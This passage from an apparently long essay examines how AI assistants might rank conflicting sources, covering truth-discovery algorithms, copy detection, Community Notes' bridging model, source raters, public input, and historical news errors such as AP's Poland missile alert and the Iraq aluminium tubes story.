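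Goldman notes that a juror has no time to compile the track records of rival witnesses. Software with an archive of dated statements could check sources' track records over many years, comparing a weather service's forecasts with the actual weather, or a city's first casualty figures with its final ones.

### Learning reliability from disagreement

Archives of checked claims are expensive to build. Truth discovery methods try to estimate each source's reliability without them, using only the pattern of agreement and disagreement among sources. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an early version for patient records that estimates how often each observer errs even when nobody knows the correct entry. TruthFinder, from 2007, applied the idea to conflicting websites.

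These methods run in a loop. Sources gain trust when their claims seem true, and claims gain probability when trusted sources make them. Here is a made-up table for the football ground:

| Question | Newspaper | Radio station | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the ground | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Year the ground opened | 1987 | 1978 | 1987 |
| Attendance at the match | 2,100 | 2,100 | 1,200 |
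| People injured | 31 | 14 | 50 |

A simple version of the loop needs two rules:

- probability of an answer = total trust of the sources that give it ÷ total trust of all the sources
- trust in a source = average probability of its answers

In round 1, all three sources start with equal trust. An answer that two sources share gets a probability of 67%, and an answer from only one source gets 33%. The newspaper agrees with another source on three questions and with neither on injuries, so its trust is the average of 67%, 67%, 67% and 33%, or 0.58. The radio station gets 0.50 and the blog 0.42.

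Round 2 repeats the calculation with these new weights. The probability that the capacity is 3,000 rises to 72%, because the two most trusted sources support it. The newspaper's figure of 31 injuries now has a probability of 39%, compared with 33% for 14 and 28% for 50. The trust scores move further apart, to 0.63 for the newspaper, 0.53 for the radio station and 0.38 for the blog. If the loop runs until the numbers stop changing, the probability of 31 injuries reaches about 43%.

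Voting could not have chosen among three different injury figures. The loop ranks 31 highest because the newspaper's other claims matched those of the other sources more often. But 43% is weak support, so an assistant with no other evidence should still report the disagreement.

Small tables can also make truth discovery look more powerful than it is. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with three sources that give birthplaces for six politicians. Two of the sources put Barack Obama's birthplace in Kenya, but in the survey's example truth discovery selects the third source's answer, Hawaii. That result cannot follow from the table alone. The source that gives Hawaii and one of the sources that give Kenya agree with each other three times, and each agrees with the remaining source once. A program using only these patterns of agreement would rate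 the two as equally reliable. It could not select the lone answer on Obama without also selecting the lone, wrong answer on George Washington. To get both right, it would need more questions or outside knowledge.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google used an iterative method to estimate the reliability of web pages from 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from over two billion pages. The extraction software made more mistakes than the pages did. If a program misread an accurate page and recorded Obama's nationality as Kenyan, the error would lower the page's estimated reliability. The team therefore estimated the reliability of each page and each extraction program at the same time.

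The results separated reliability from popularity quite well. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were among the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a page, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy. The team also checked by hand 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy. A ranking by links would have placed most of those 85 low, since only 20 had a PageRank score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

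The loop worked best when the team set the initial trust scores with Freebase, a large database of facts. This roughly halved the main measure of error, from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied the answers that counted as true in the test, so the improvement partly reflects agreement with Freebase. More importantly, the method can learn how to rank millions of sites, but its most accurate version starts from a database that somebody chose to treat as an authority.

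### Copying

The loop raises a source's trust when other sources agree with it, and copying produces agreement without adding evidence. Suppose the football table also included two websites that copy the blog word for word. In round 1, the blog's figure of 50 injured would get three of the five votes, or 60%, and the blog's trust would rise to 0.65, ahead of the newspaper at 0.45 and the radio station at 0.30. In round 2, the figure of 50 would reach 72%. The blog would have gone from the least trusted source to the most trusted, and each further round would make this worse.

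Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, saw this happen with real data. They collected figures from 55 stock-market sites and 38 flight-information sites in 2011 and ran many truth-discovery methods on them. These are some of the results for one day in each field, as the percentage of reference answers that each method got right:

| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
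| Most common answer | 90.8 | 86.4 |
| Most common answer, with known copiers removed | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| TruthFinder | 91.1 | 79.3 |
| TruthFinder, given each site's measured reliability | 92.3 | 95.7 |
| AccuCopy, a loop that also looks for copying | 89.2 | 94.3 |
| Best single site | 93 | 91 |

On flight data, TruthFinder did worse than taking the most common answer, because groups of inaccurate sites shared their data and the algorithm counted their agreement as accuracy. When the researchers gave it each site's measured reliability, it got 95.7% right. The problem was therefore how it learned the trust scores, not how it used them, which supports checking sources properly and recording the results.

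The results for the best single site are also a problem for evidence weighting. On stocks, no method without outside help beat the best site, which the researchers scored on all the questions, including those it didn't answer. A designer who had ranked that site first would have done just as well with much less work. On flights, the best loop beat the best site by about three points. But the designer would have had to know which site was best, and well-known names were an imperfect guide. Bloomberg matched only 83% of the reference answers, though probably because it defined some statistics differently.

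AccuCopy detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava express this idea in terms of probability in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Accurate sites will agree on true answers even without copying, so that agreement is weak evidence of copying. But a question can have many wrong answers, so two independent sites will rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each site errs on 20% of questions, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Their formulas then give a shared right answer a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of copying, and a shared wrong answer a ratio of about 40.

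Using this requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the program is meant to work out. It therefore estimates copying in the same loop as everything else. In the paper's example, five sources name the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about all of them, and the fourth and fifth copied from the third. A vote gets three researchers wrong. Once the program discounts the copiers, it gets four right, and its higher estimate of the first source's accuracy then leads it to the right answer for the fifth.

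Copy detection can make mistakes. On stock data, AccuCopy did worse than a simple vote because it treated figures very close to the truth as errors, and so mistook sites that shared them for copiers. Copy detection can also make truth finding 10 to 100 times slower, according to Li, Dong and colleagues in *Scaling up Copy Detection*. *Knowledge-Based Trust* left the problem of detecting copying across billions of pages unsolved.

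### Shared error and too few claims

Sources can also share an error without copying one another, for instance because they relied on the same faulty instrument or made the same natural assumption. Li, Dong and colleagues examined 20 of AccuCopy's mistakes on flight data. In 7 of them, more than half of the sites gave the wrong value, and the researchers did not expect better knowledge of reliability or copying to fix these. A method that uses only the sources' answers cannot detect when most of them are wrong. The airline's own website had the right answer, but an assistant would have needed a reason to trust it over the majority.

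Even that description assumes an authority, because the researchers used the airlines' websites as the reference answers for flights and a vote among five popular financial sites for stocks. They had little choice, since nobody could time every flight in person, but this kind of test can't reveal an error that the reference sites share.

Sources can conflict even when none of them is wrong. In the sample of stock data that the researchers examined by hand, 46% of the inconsistencies arose because sites used the same label for different quantities, such as quarterly and yearly dividends. Trusting one site over another does not resolve these conflicts, so the assistant has to check what each figure covers.

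Giving a source a separate trust score for each kind of fact can help when it is good at some things and bad at others. Doing this raised a related method's average accuracy over a month from 93.2% to 94.1% on stocks and from 86.6% to 95.6% on flights. This partly addresses the worry that such detailed scores would be mostly noise, but the sites each supplied thousands of figures, so there was plenty of data for every category.

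Most web pages offer nothing like that. In the data for *Knowledge-Based Trust*, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five facts, and the team could estimate the accuracy of about 119 million pages out of more than two billion. Some of the facts were also too trivial to be useful. A site about Hindi films can build a perfect record by correctly stating that each film is in Hindi, but that doesn't show whether its box-office figures are right.

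Breaking news has the fewest checkable claims. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, who built a tool for comparing conflicting claims online, note that claims are hard to judge in a crisis, when only a few observers have reported and nobody knows much about them. On the morning after the stand collapse, an assistant has three figures for the number of injured and no earlier claims from the spectator. It can look for how she counted and whether anyone else counted separately. If the pages don't contain the answers, it can weigh only who is speaking.

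## Who should set the ranking: companies, raters, governments or readers

Even an assistant that weighs evidence has to start with an estimate of how reliable the city, the newspaper and the spectator are. AI companies now supply that estimate, sometimes without meaning to. Outside raters, governments or readers could supply it instead.

### Companies

People blame OpenAI when ChatGPT gives the wrong number of injured, so OpenAI has a reason to rank its sources well. It can also run tests that outsiders can't. Twitter ran such a test on Birdwatch (now X's Community Notes), a programme in which users attach short corrections to misleading posts. It showed these notes to some users at random and hid them from others. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that users who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. An AI company could similarly try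 two rankings on live questions and keep the one that produced correct answers more often. If it still ranked sources badly, its users could move to a competitor.

But users leave an assistant only over faults they notice. Someone who reads "The collapse injured 14 people" and never learns that a newspaper reported 31 injuries has no reason to try another assistant. A few companies' assistants also answer most of the questions people ask AI, so one bad ranking can mislead many people at once.

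Companies can reply that they could let outsiders inspect their methods. X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, and *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses 212.9 million of those ratings to show that the system overlooks an important kind of disagreement. But X still controls how much outsiders can check. It offers only its latest snapshot of the data, so nobody can now download the file behind the study's main results.

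### Outside raters

Raters argue that chatbots cite good and bad sources side by side and that users can't tell them apart. NewsGuard gives the example of ChatGPT answering a question about Ukrainian border crossings by citing TASS, a news agency owned by the Russian government that NewsGuard scores at 15 out of 100. If a rater publishes its criteria, a publisher can point to specific ones when it appeals its rating. If several AI companies use the same ratings, one successful appeal corrects the publisher's rating for all of them.

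Critics object that raters have political leanings and customers. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side. NewsGuard sells ratings to businesses and the public, and it also runs the audits that show chatbots repeating false claims. Its figures may well be right, but it shouldn't be the only one measuring the problem, because it sells a remedy.

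One reply to the charge of bias is that Community Notes, which uses a very different method, also flags Republicans more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation. This finding comes from a 2025 working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, as summarised by the online publication Indicator. A note appears only when users who usually disagree both find it helpful, so the leanings of professional fact-checkers can't explain the result. The comparison is imperfect because users choose which posts to annotate. The charge that raters depend on their customers is harder to answer, although an AI company that used several raters would at least not rely on any one rater's finances.

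### Governments

A government can make ranking rules that bind every company, courts can review those rules, and voters can remove the government. Some countries already require television services to give public broadcasters a prominent place in their menus, so that people can find the programmes they pay for. A similar law could require AI companies to rank public broadcasters or national statistics offices first.

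But the state is a party to many disputes of fact. In the stand collapse, the city's inspectors had approved the stand, and the city may have to compensate the injured. A law that put official figures first would make the city's count of 14 the answer, even though the city has a financial interest in the count.

Defenders of a public ranking can answer that the law could give priority only to bodies that ministers don't control, and withhold it where a public body has something to lose. That exception would be hard to define, since voters judge governments by figures for crime, unemployment and deaths in epidemics. A more modest law could leave the ranking to companies and require them to disclose it.

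### Readers choosing for themselves

Readers live with the consequences of what they believe, so they have a good claim to decide whom to trust. Leaving the choice to them also limits the damage from a mistake, because a bad list misleads only the reader who made it. The main worry is that people will choose sources that flatter them.

Google already lets readers set part of a ranking. Readers pick their favourite sites, and Google shows those sites more often in Top Stories, a group of news links in its search results. *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* (Osborn, 2025) announced the feature for the United States and India in August 2025. Readers had chosen more than 200,000 different sites by April, according to Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026). A month later, Google put the number at over 345,000 and extended the feature to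 AI answers (*New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*). Any site that publishes fresh content is eligible, with no test of accuracy.

In Top Stories, a reader's choices change which links appear. For AI answers, Google describes only a "Preferred" label on links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Preferred Sources Label In AI Mode Citations* (2026), published during a trial of the label, leaves open whether choosing a site also made Google more likely to cite it. If the feature only adds a label, a reader who prefers the newspaper may still get the city's figure of 14, with the newspaper's link labeled underneath if it appears.

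Google reports that people are twice as likely to click on a source they have marked as preferred. That suggests they like the sites they picked, but it doesn't show that those sites are accurate. Another label in the same update, "Highly Cited", may do more to help readers judge a claim. Google is adding it to more articles that many other stories cite, and showing when another article refers to one of them. A reader could use this to see that three pages all rely on the same report.

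Another option is for a rater to score sources and for readers to decide how to use the scores. Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, has shown its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The scores appear after the chatbot has written its answer, so they help only readers who look at them and are willing to doubt what they have just read.

A field experiment suggests that labels like these may change little. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) placed labels at random in people's social media feeds and search results. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968 of them. After three weeks they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. They could also rule out even small effects on belief in popular false claims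 about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. Labels beside a chatbot's citations might work differently, but users seem to pay little attention to the quality of those sources.

An assistant can also describe the disagreement in its answer: "The city reports 14 people injured and a newspaper reports 31. A spectator who helped carry people out says she counted at least 50." Readers may trust a correction slightly more when it comes with reasons. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* describes an experiment in which people gave simple warnings from experts an average trust score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 for notes that explained what was wrong with the post. But somebody still has to decide which disagreements to report, because an assistant that mentions every figure on the web gives a joke post the same standing as the city's count.

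### What groups of readers get right

Individual readers may choose badly, but groups of them can judge sources fairly well. In Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, 1,010 Americans in one online survey and 970 in another rated how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted them. The sites were mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that publish invented stories. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives average trust scores from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5:

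| Sites | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Highly partisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The parties disagreed about the mainstream outlets but had an equally low opinion of the partisan and fake ones. Pennycook and Rand averaged the ratings, giving each party equal weight. With one exception, every mainstream source scored above every partisan or fake one in both surveys. The balanced ratings also had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

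That correlation is weaker evidence about mainstream outlets than it looks. In a passage that Nieman Lab quotes, the researchers acknowledge that the agreement came largely from both groups giving very low scores to the partisan and fake sites. The two groups disagreed much more about the mainstream outlets. Suppose laypeople and fact-checkers both score 20 sites about one point above the other 40, and their scores otherwise vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The correlation would still be about 0.90, even though the two groups didn't agree on which of the 20 was best.

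If each party gets equal weight, the scores in the table average 2.8 for Fox News and 2.6 for mainstream outlets as a group. The fact-checkers, however, gave Fox News 0.48, *USA Today* 0.73 and the *New York Times* 1.00 on the 0-to-1 scale that Lin and colleagues use. A balanced group of laypeople could therefore help an assistant exclude bad sites, but it would be a poor guide when a city government and a national newspaper disagree about how many people were injured.

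The balanced ratings also depended on people judging sites they did not know. Facebook had planned in 2018 to count only ratings from people familiar with a source. When Pennycook and Rand tried this on their data, the ratings separated good sites from bad ones much less well. Rand told MIT News this happened because the people who know fake news sites are mostly the people who like them. Everyone else distrusts an unfamiliar name, which is usually wise but unfair to a good local newspaper that few people have heard of. The researchers suggest showing people sample articles before they rate a site.

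People might also rate less honestly if they knew that their ratings affected what others see. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2019) examined this. According to Wojcik and colleagues, people on both sides of politics still agreed about the quality of news sources after learning that their ratings might influence social media feeds. This is reassuring about ordinary participants, but it doesn't rule out an organised campaign by a site's fans. All these studies of lay ratings were about news in the United States, and Rand warned that the results might not hold in countries with less press freedom.

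Laypeople can rate individual claims, not just whole sites. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, each participant judged the accuracy of 20 articles from a set of 207, and small, politically balanced groups did about as well as professional fact-checkers. An assistant that weighs evidence could therefore use lay judgments too.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Pennycook and Rand needed to know each person's party to balance the ratings. Community Notes does something similar without asking. Users rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software looks for "bridging" notes, which appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik and colleagues predict each rating, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, with this formula:

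predicted rating = general mean + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful. The rater's term is higher for people who rate more generously than average. Viewpoint scores can be positive or negative, so their product raises the prediction when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

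The software finds all these numbers together by searching for the values that best reproduce people's ratings. People who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint scores. The model also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for the note's own term as for the viewpoint scores. It therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and a note's own term is high only if people on both sides rate the note well.

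In a made-up example, two notes each receive 100 ratings. The general mean is 0.40, every rater is of average generosity, and the raters' viewpoint scores are +1 on one side and −1 on the other.

| | Helpful ratings, side +1 | Helpful ratings, side −1 | Helpful overall | Note's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Note B | 43 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 86% | 0.42 |

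X shows a note if its term is at least 0.40 and it passes further checks, so only Note B can appear. A simple vote would have ranked Note A first. Birdwatch's original rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have accepted both.

When the two sides' viewpoints are equally strong, as they are here, the note's term is roughly the average of the two sides' verdicts minus the general mean, no matter how many people are on each side. For Note A, the verdicts are 100% and 0%, so the term is roughly 0.50 minus 0.40, or 0.10. Pennycook and Rand did something similar when they gave each party equal weight.

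In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the original voting rule, the reduction was 22%. But Twitter used that survey to choose among several algorithms, and the algorithm that does best in such a comparison often owes part of its result to chance. In a later survey of the chosen algorithm, the reduction was 26%.

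Bridging is also slow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. The penalty acts like about nine extra ratings that pull the note's term towards zero. If Note B had 20 ratings instead of 100, in the same proportions, it would score about 0.32 and stay hidden. Publication rates also vary by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of notes about immigration. X can leave a disputed post without a note, but an assistant has to give some answer to a question about immigration.

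### Rating sources instead of notes

An AI company could apply the same formula to sources by replacing the note's term with a source's term. A newspaper would rank high if people who usually disagree with each other trusted it. Speed would matter less than it does for notes, because ratings of a newspaper can build up over years.

Other problems would get worse. People can read a whole note before they rate it, but nobody reads everything a newspaper publishes, so raters would mostly be judging its reputation. Most people would know only a few of the sources. If only those who knew a site rated it, its fans would be overrepresented, as under Facebook's plan. A source's score would affect every answer that draws on it, so organised groups would have more to gain from manipulating the score.

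Community Notes seems to overlook disagreement about whether to trust institutions, which would matter even more for ranking sources. X's model gives each rater and note a single viewpoint score, which corresponds roughly to left and right. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second score, the model predicted ratings clearly better, while a third added very little. They interpret the second score as trust in institutions, because notes about Covid-19 and Ukraine are furthest from neutral on it and notes about immigration are close to neutral. They did not measure this trust directly.

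Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also near neutral on the second score, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Adding the second score to the model would not by itself get them published, because the model's terms for the notes themselves are low with or without it.

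Ratings of a government statistics office or a public health agency would depend heavily on how much the raters trust institutions. Those who trust institutions would score the agency high and those who don't would score it low, so its overall score would be middling however accurate its figures were. If the designer required agreement across both kinds of disagreement, the agency would need approval from people who distrust agencies in general.

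Distrust may not be as strong as that suggests. *Is trust a zero-sum game?* reports three studies of Americans in which both Republicans and Democrats trusted a mainstream source more than one that opposed the mainstream. In the first study, Republicans' average trust was 4.43 for the mainstream source and 3.24 for the opposing one, while Democrats' averages were 5.58 and 2.60. Many institutions might therefore score reasonably well under bridging, but their scores would still depend on how many people trust them as well as how often they are right.

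### Asking the public for rules

People can also help write the rules without rating sources. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that AI developers should not alone decide how their models behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region.

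Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Polis groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that different groups support, another form of bridging. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They formed two opinion groups but agreed on most statements. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training a model. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's list, and the public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality.

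None of the 75 principles covers which sources a model should trust or what it should do when they conflict. The closest ones favour answers that reflect all sides, stick to facts rather than opinion, point users to other sources, and avoid information that the model isn't confident about. For the stand collapse, the principle about reflecting all sides suggests giving all three figures, while the one about confidence might mean giving none. The preference for facts over opinion doesn't help, because all three sources present their figures as facts.

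A similar exercise could ask people to vote on more specific rules, such as "For injuries in an accident, prefer hospital records to statements from whoever was responsible for safety." People could judge that rule without knowing any particular website. Their votes would show which rules they consider fair, but someone would still have to check whether hospital records are more accurate.

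## When leading sources were wrong, and what each method would have said

How much an assistant gains by deferring to an authority depends on how often the authority is wrong. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley tried to measure this for newspapers. He asked the people cited in 1,000 articles from three local papers to mark any mistakes, and found errors in 46% of the articles he could analyse. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that later studies using his method mostly found rates between 40% and 60%.

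Scott Maier, who taught journalism at the University of Oregon, ran the largest of these surveys. He sent 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers to people named in them, and 68% replied. Those who replied found factual errors, such as a wrong name or number, in 48% of the stories. Some accounts give 61%, but Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that this figure includes "subjective" errors, where the facts are right but the person named in the story finds it misleading.

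In 2008 Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey in Europe. People found factual errors in 60% of 504 Swiss stories. The figure for Italy was 52%, but only 15% of the Italians replied, so it means little. These are some of the errors that people reported, as a percentage of stories:

| Kind of error | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0 | 26.5 |
| Wrong headline | 14.7 | 26.6 |
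| Wrong number | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Misspelling | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| Wrong job title | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Wrong name | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong date | 2.2 | 3.1 |

These are rates per story, but an assistant usually needs only one fact. Suppose a story contains 30 checkable facts and errors fall on them at random. An error rate of about 2.2% per fact would then put a mistake in 48% of stories. Similarly, if a typical US story contains five numbers, each one is right about 97% of the time. A newspaper can therefore make a mistake in half its stories and still be a very good source for most single facts.

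The gap between newspapers was also fairly small. The best US paper had factual errors in 42% of its stories and the worst in 57%, so an assistant that switched from the worst to the best would avoid only about a quarter of the flawed stories. Ranking ordinary newspapers against one another improves accuracy much less than excluding sites that invent their news.

The people named in a story are imperfect judges of its accuracy. Reporters often disagree with them about what counts as an error, and an early study found that people are less critical of reporters they know. In a 2009 Irish survey, only 3.4% of 134 respondents called the errors they found serious, but when the researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves, they found mistakes in 29. All these surveys are old, and the larger ones covered regional papers, not the international outlets at the top of most rankings.

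### Errors that nobody corrects

An assistant with a fixed ranking may wait a long time for its top source to correct a mistake. Maier's *Let's Talk*, in Nieman Reports, describes a follow-up study of 1,220 stories that contained errors according to the people named in them. Newspapers corrected 23 of them, or just under 2%. Only about one person in ten had told the newspaper about a mistake, and many thought the errors too trivial to matter. But complaining hardly helped, since newspapers corrected only four of the 130 stories that people complained about.

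Correction counts are also a poor measure of reliability. When the US broadcaster NPR began looking harder for its mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, presumably because it was catching more of its errors. A system that marked sources down for each correction would have lowered NPR's score for finding and admitting its mistakes.

Newer research mostly studies errors that organisations admit. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 234 corrections published by the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei* by type. Many concerned a single word or number. Software could catch some of these errors by comparing the story with other reports, provided those reports had not copied the story.

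Errors can survive in copies of a text after the official source has corrected them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 1,764 official corrections to European Union laws in French and Italian. For at least 124 of them (7%), the faulty passage was still in a large collection of web text of the kind that companies use to train AI. In 113 of those cases, the researchers confirmed the passage on a page outside the EU's own websites. A ranking that puts the EU first has a clear advantage here, because an assistant that goes to the official text is more likely to find the corrected wording.

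### AP and the missile in Poland

Famous errors show what information an assistant would have had at the time, but not how often a source is wrong, because people remember these errors for being unusual.

On 15 November 2022, as Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, an explosion killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Shortly before 2 pm in Washington, the news agency AP, citing "a senior U.S. intelligence official," sent out an alert that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member. Thousands of newsrooms received the alert, and Reuters and others repeated it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. Within minutes, commentators were asking whether NATO would go to war.

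Photographs of the debris were already online. A user of Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, wrote in a note that independent analysts had found the debris consistent with a Ukrainian S-300 air defence missile, but that nobody had yet confirmed whose missile it was. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2022) preserves the note, which links to two analysts' posts. Going by the time stamps in their ID numbers, the posts appeared 42 and 49 minutes after AP's alert.

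Russia has S-300s too, so identifying the missile as one did not show who fired it. Cazalet (2022), in *Assessing the Causes of the Przewodów Incident*, reports that the nearest Russian S-300 units were an estimated 800 km away, much too far for a missile that had simply missed its target. A Ukrainian crew aiming at a passing Russian missile could easily have sent its own towards Poland. But The Insider reports that a Polish journalist matched the fragments to a Russian cruise missile instead. An assistant weighing the evidence would have had to choose between amateur and professional readings of a few photographs.

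Putting governments first would not have settled the matter, because the governments disagreed. Responsible Statecraft's *How a lightly-sourced AP story almost set off World War III* (2022) gives the order of events:

| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2 pm | AP's alert goes out, and the Pentagon's spokesman says that he cannot confirm it |
| Later that afternoon | Russia denies striking targets near the border |
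| 4:35 pm | Ukraine's foreign minister calls the air defence explanation a Russian conspiracy theory |
| Nearly midnight | AP reports that three US officials think Ukraine probably fired the missile |

Fortune (2022) reported that Poland's foreign ministry called the missile Russian-made, but the Polish president did not know who had fired it. AP took the original story down about a day after the alert. Ukraine still denied firing the missile. The least trusted of the four governments was probably right about who fired it.

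AP's reasoning resembled strict deference to authority. According to ThePrint, which relies on Semafor, a senior editor had previously approved the anonymous official as a source but reportedly did not know about this tip. In an internal discussion, one AP journalist remarked, "I can't imagine a US intelligence official would be wrong on this," which became the title of a MetaFilter thread (2022).

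Outsiders also could not easily tell how many independent sources the claim had. AP (2022) also cited "a second person" in an early version of the story, and Fox News cited its own source, a senior US official. These people could have been separate witnesses or could have heard the same rumour.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how strongly the public evidence supported each explanation. Suppose a Russian and a Ukrainian missile start out equally likely. If AP's report is five times as likely when the missile is Russian, the probability of a Russian missile rises to 83%. If the analysts' identification is eight times as likely when the missile is Ukrainian, that probability then falls to 38%. This is a reason to tell the user that nobody knows yet and that the debris suggests a Ukrainian air-defence missile, but it would not have justified announcing that the missile was Ukrainian.

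### The New York Times and Iraq's aluminium tubes

On 8 September 2002, six months before the United States invaded Iraq, the *New York Times* led with the headline "U.S. Says Hussein Intensified Quest for A-Bomb Parts". Iraq had tried to import thousands of strong aluminium tubes, and officials told the paper that their only possible use was in centrifuges that enrich uranium for a bomb.

That same morning, Vice President Dick Cheney discussed the tubes on television and said the story was "now public". Massing (2004), who reconstructed the coverage, notes that other senior officials also cited the story. An assistant would have found the US government and the country's leading newspaper in agreement, but the newspaper had its information from the government, so there was only one authority.

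Doubts reached the public slowly. Two days before the *Times* story, the Washington bureau of Knight Ridder, a chain of about 30 newspapers, published a report headlined "Lack of hard evidence of Iraqi weapons worries top U.S. officials", though it was not specifically about the tubes (Ritea, 2004, *Going It Alone*). David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector, told the *Times* that many centrifuge experts thought the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets. On 13 September the paper mentioned a debate in the sixth paragraph of a story and quoted an official who dismissed it as "a footnote". The *Washington Post* then reported the experts' doubts on page A18.

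In January 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, challenged the claim about the tubes. *The New York Times* reported this on page A10. Its editors admitted failings in an unusual note to readers, *The Times and Iraq* (2004), more than 20 months after the tubes story and over a year after the invasion. The note also appeared on page A10, a placement the paper's public editor questioned in *Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2004).

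A fixed ranking could have done better than the *Times*, depending on its order. If it had placed the nuclear inspectors above national governments on nuclear questions, the assistant would have changed its answer in January, before the war. If it had placed the US government or the *Times* first, the assistant would have kept the wrong answer until after the war.

Other claims about Iraqi weapons came from defectors. In June 2002 the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, sent a US Senate committee a list of 108 news reports that used information from its defectors. There were only six of them, according to On the Media, a radio programme that interviewed Jonathan Landay of Knight Ridder about the list. The reports appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Times* of London and several Knight Ridder papers. A high score for any of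 these outlets would have been a bad guide to those stories. The text was a better guide, since many of the stories stated that nobody had independently verified the claims.

Knight Ridder's reporters did better partly because they had less access. Warren Strobel told Ritea that the *Times* mainly spoke to senior officials, while he and Landay mostly spoke to lower-level people. Their editor said these people were "closest to the information". An assistant that ranks a minister above an analyst would have the order wrong whenever the analyst has examined the evidence and the minister has only read a summary.

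Only hindsight, though, would justify expecting an assistant in September 2002 to deny that Iraq had a weapons programme. Knight Ridder's dissenting reports also relied on anonymous officials, and one of the reports described it as well known that Iraq was trying to rebuild its programmes. Landay has said that he too believed Iraq had illicit weapons until he began reporting on the subject. In October the CIA published a summary showing that most of the intelligence agencies still thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The evidence supported calling the claim unproven and, by January, doubtful.

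### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 pm on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion killed many people at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. The *New York Times* soon ran the headline "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says". Reuters, AP, the BBC, CNN and others published versions of the same claim and later corrected them, according to Poynter (2023). The king of Jordan cancelled a meeting with President Biden, and protests broke out across the Middle East.

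The headline combined three claims that deserved different degrees of trust. An explosion at the hospital was easy to confirm. A health ministry is well placed to count the dead, but it can't do so accurately within minutes. It has no special knowledge of who fired a weapon, and this ministry was part of an administration run by Hamas, one of the two sides in the war.

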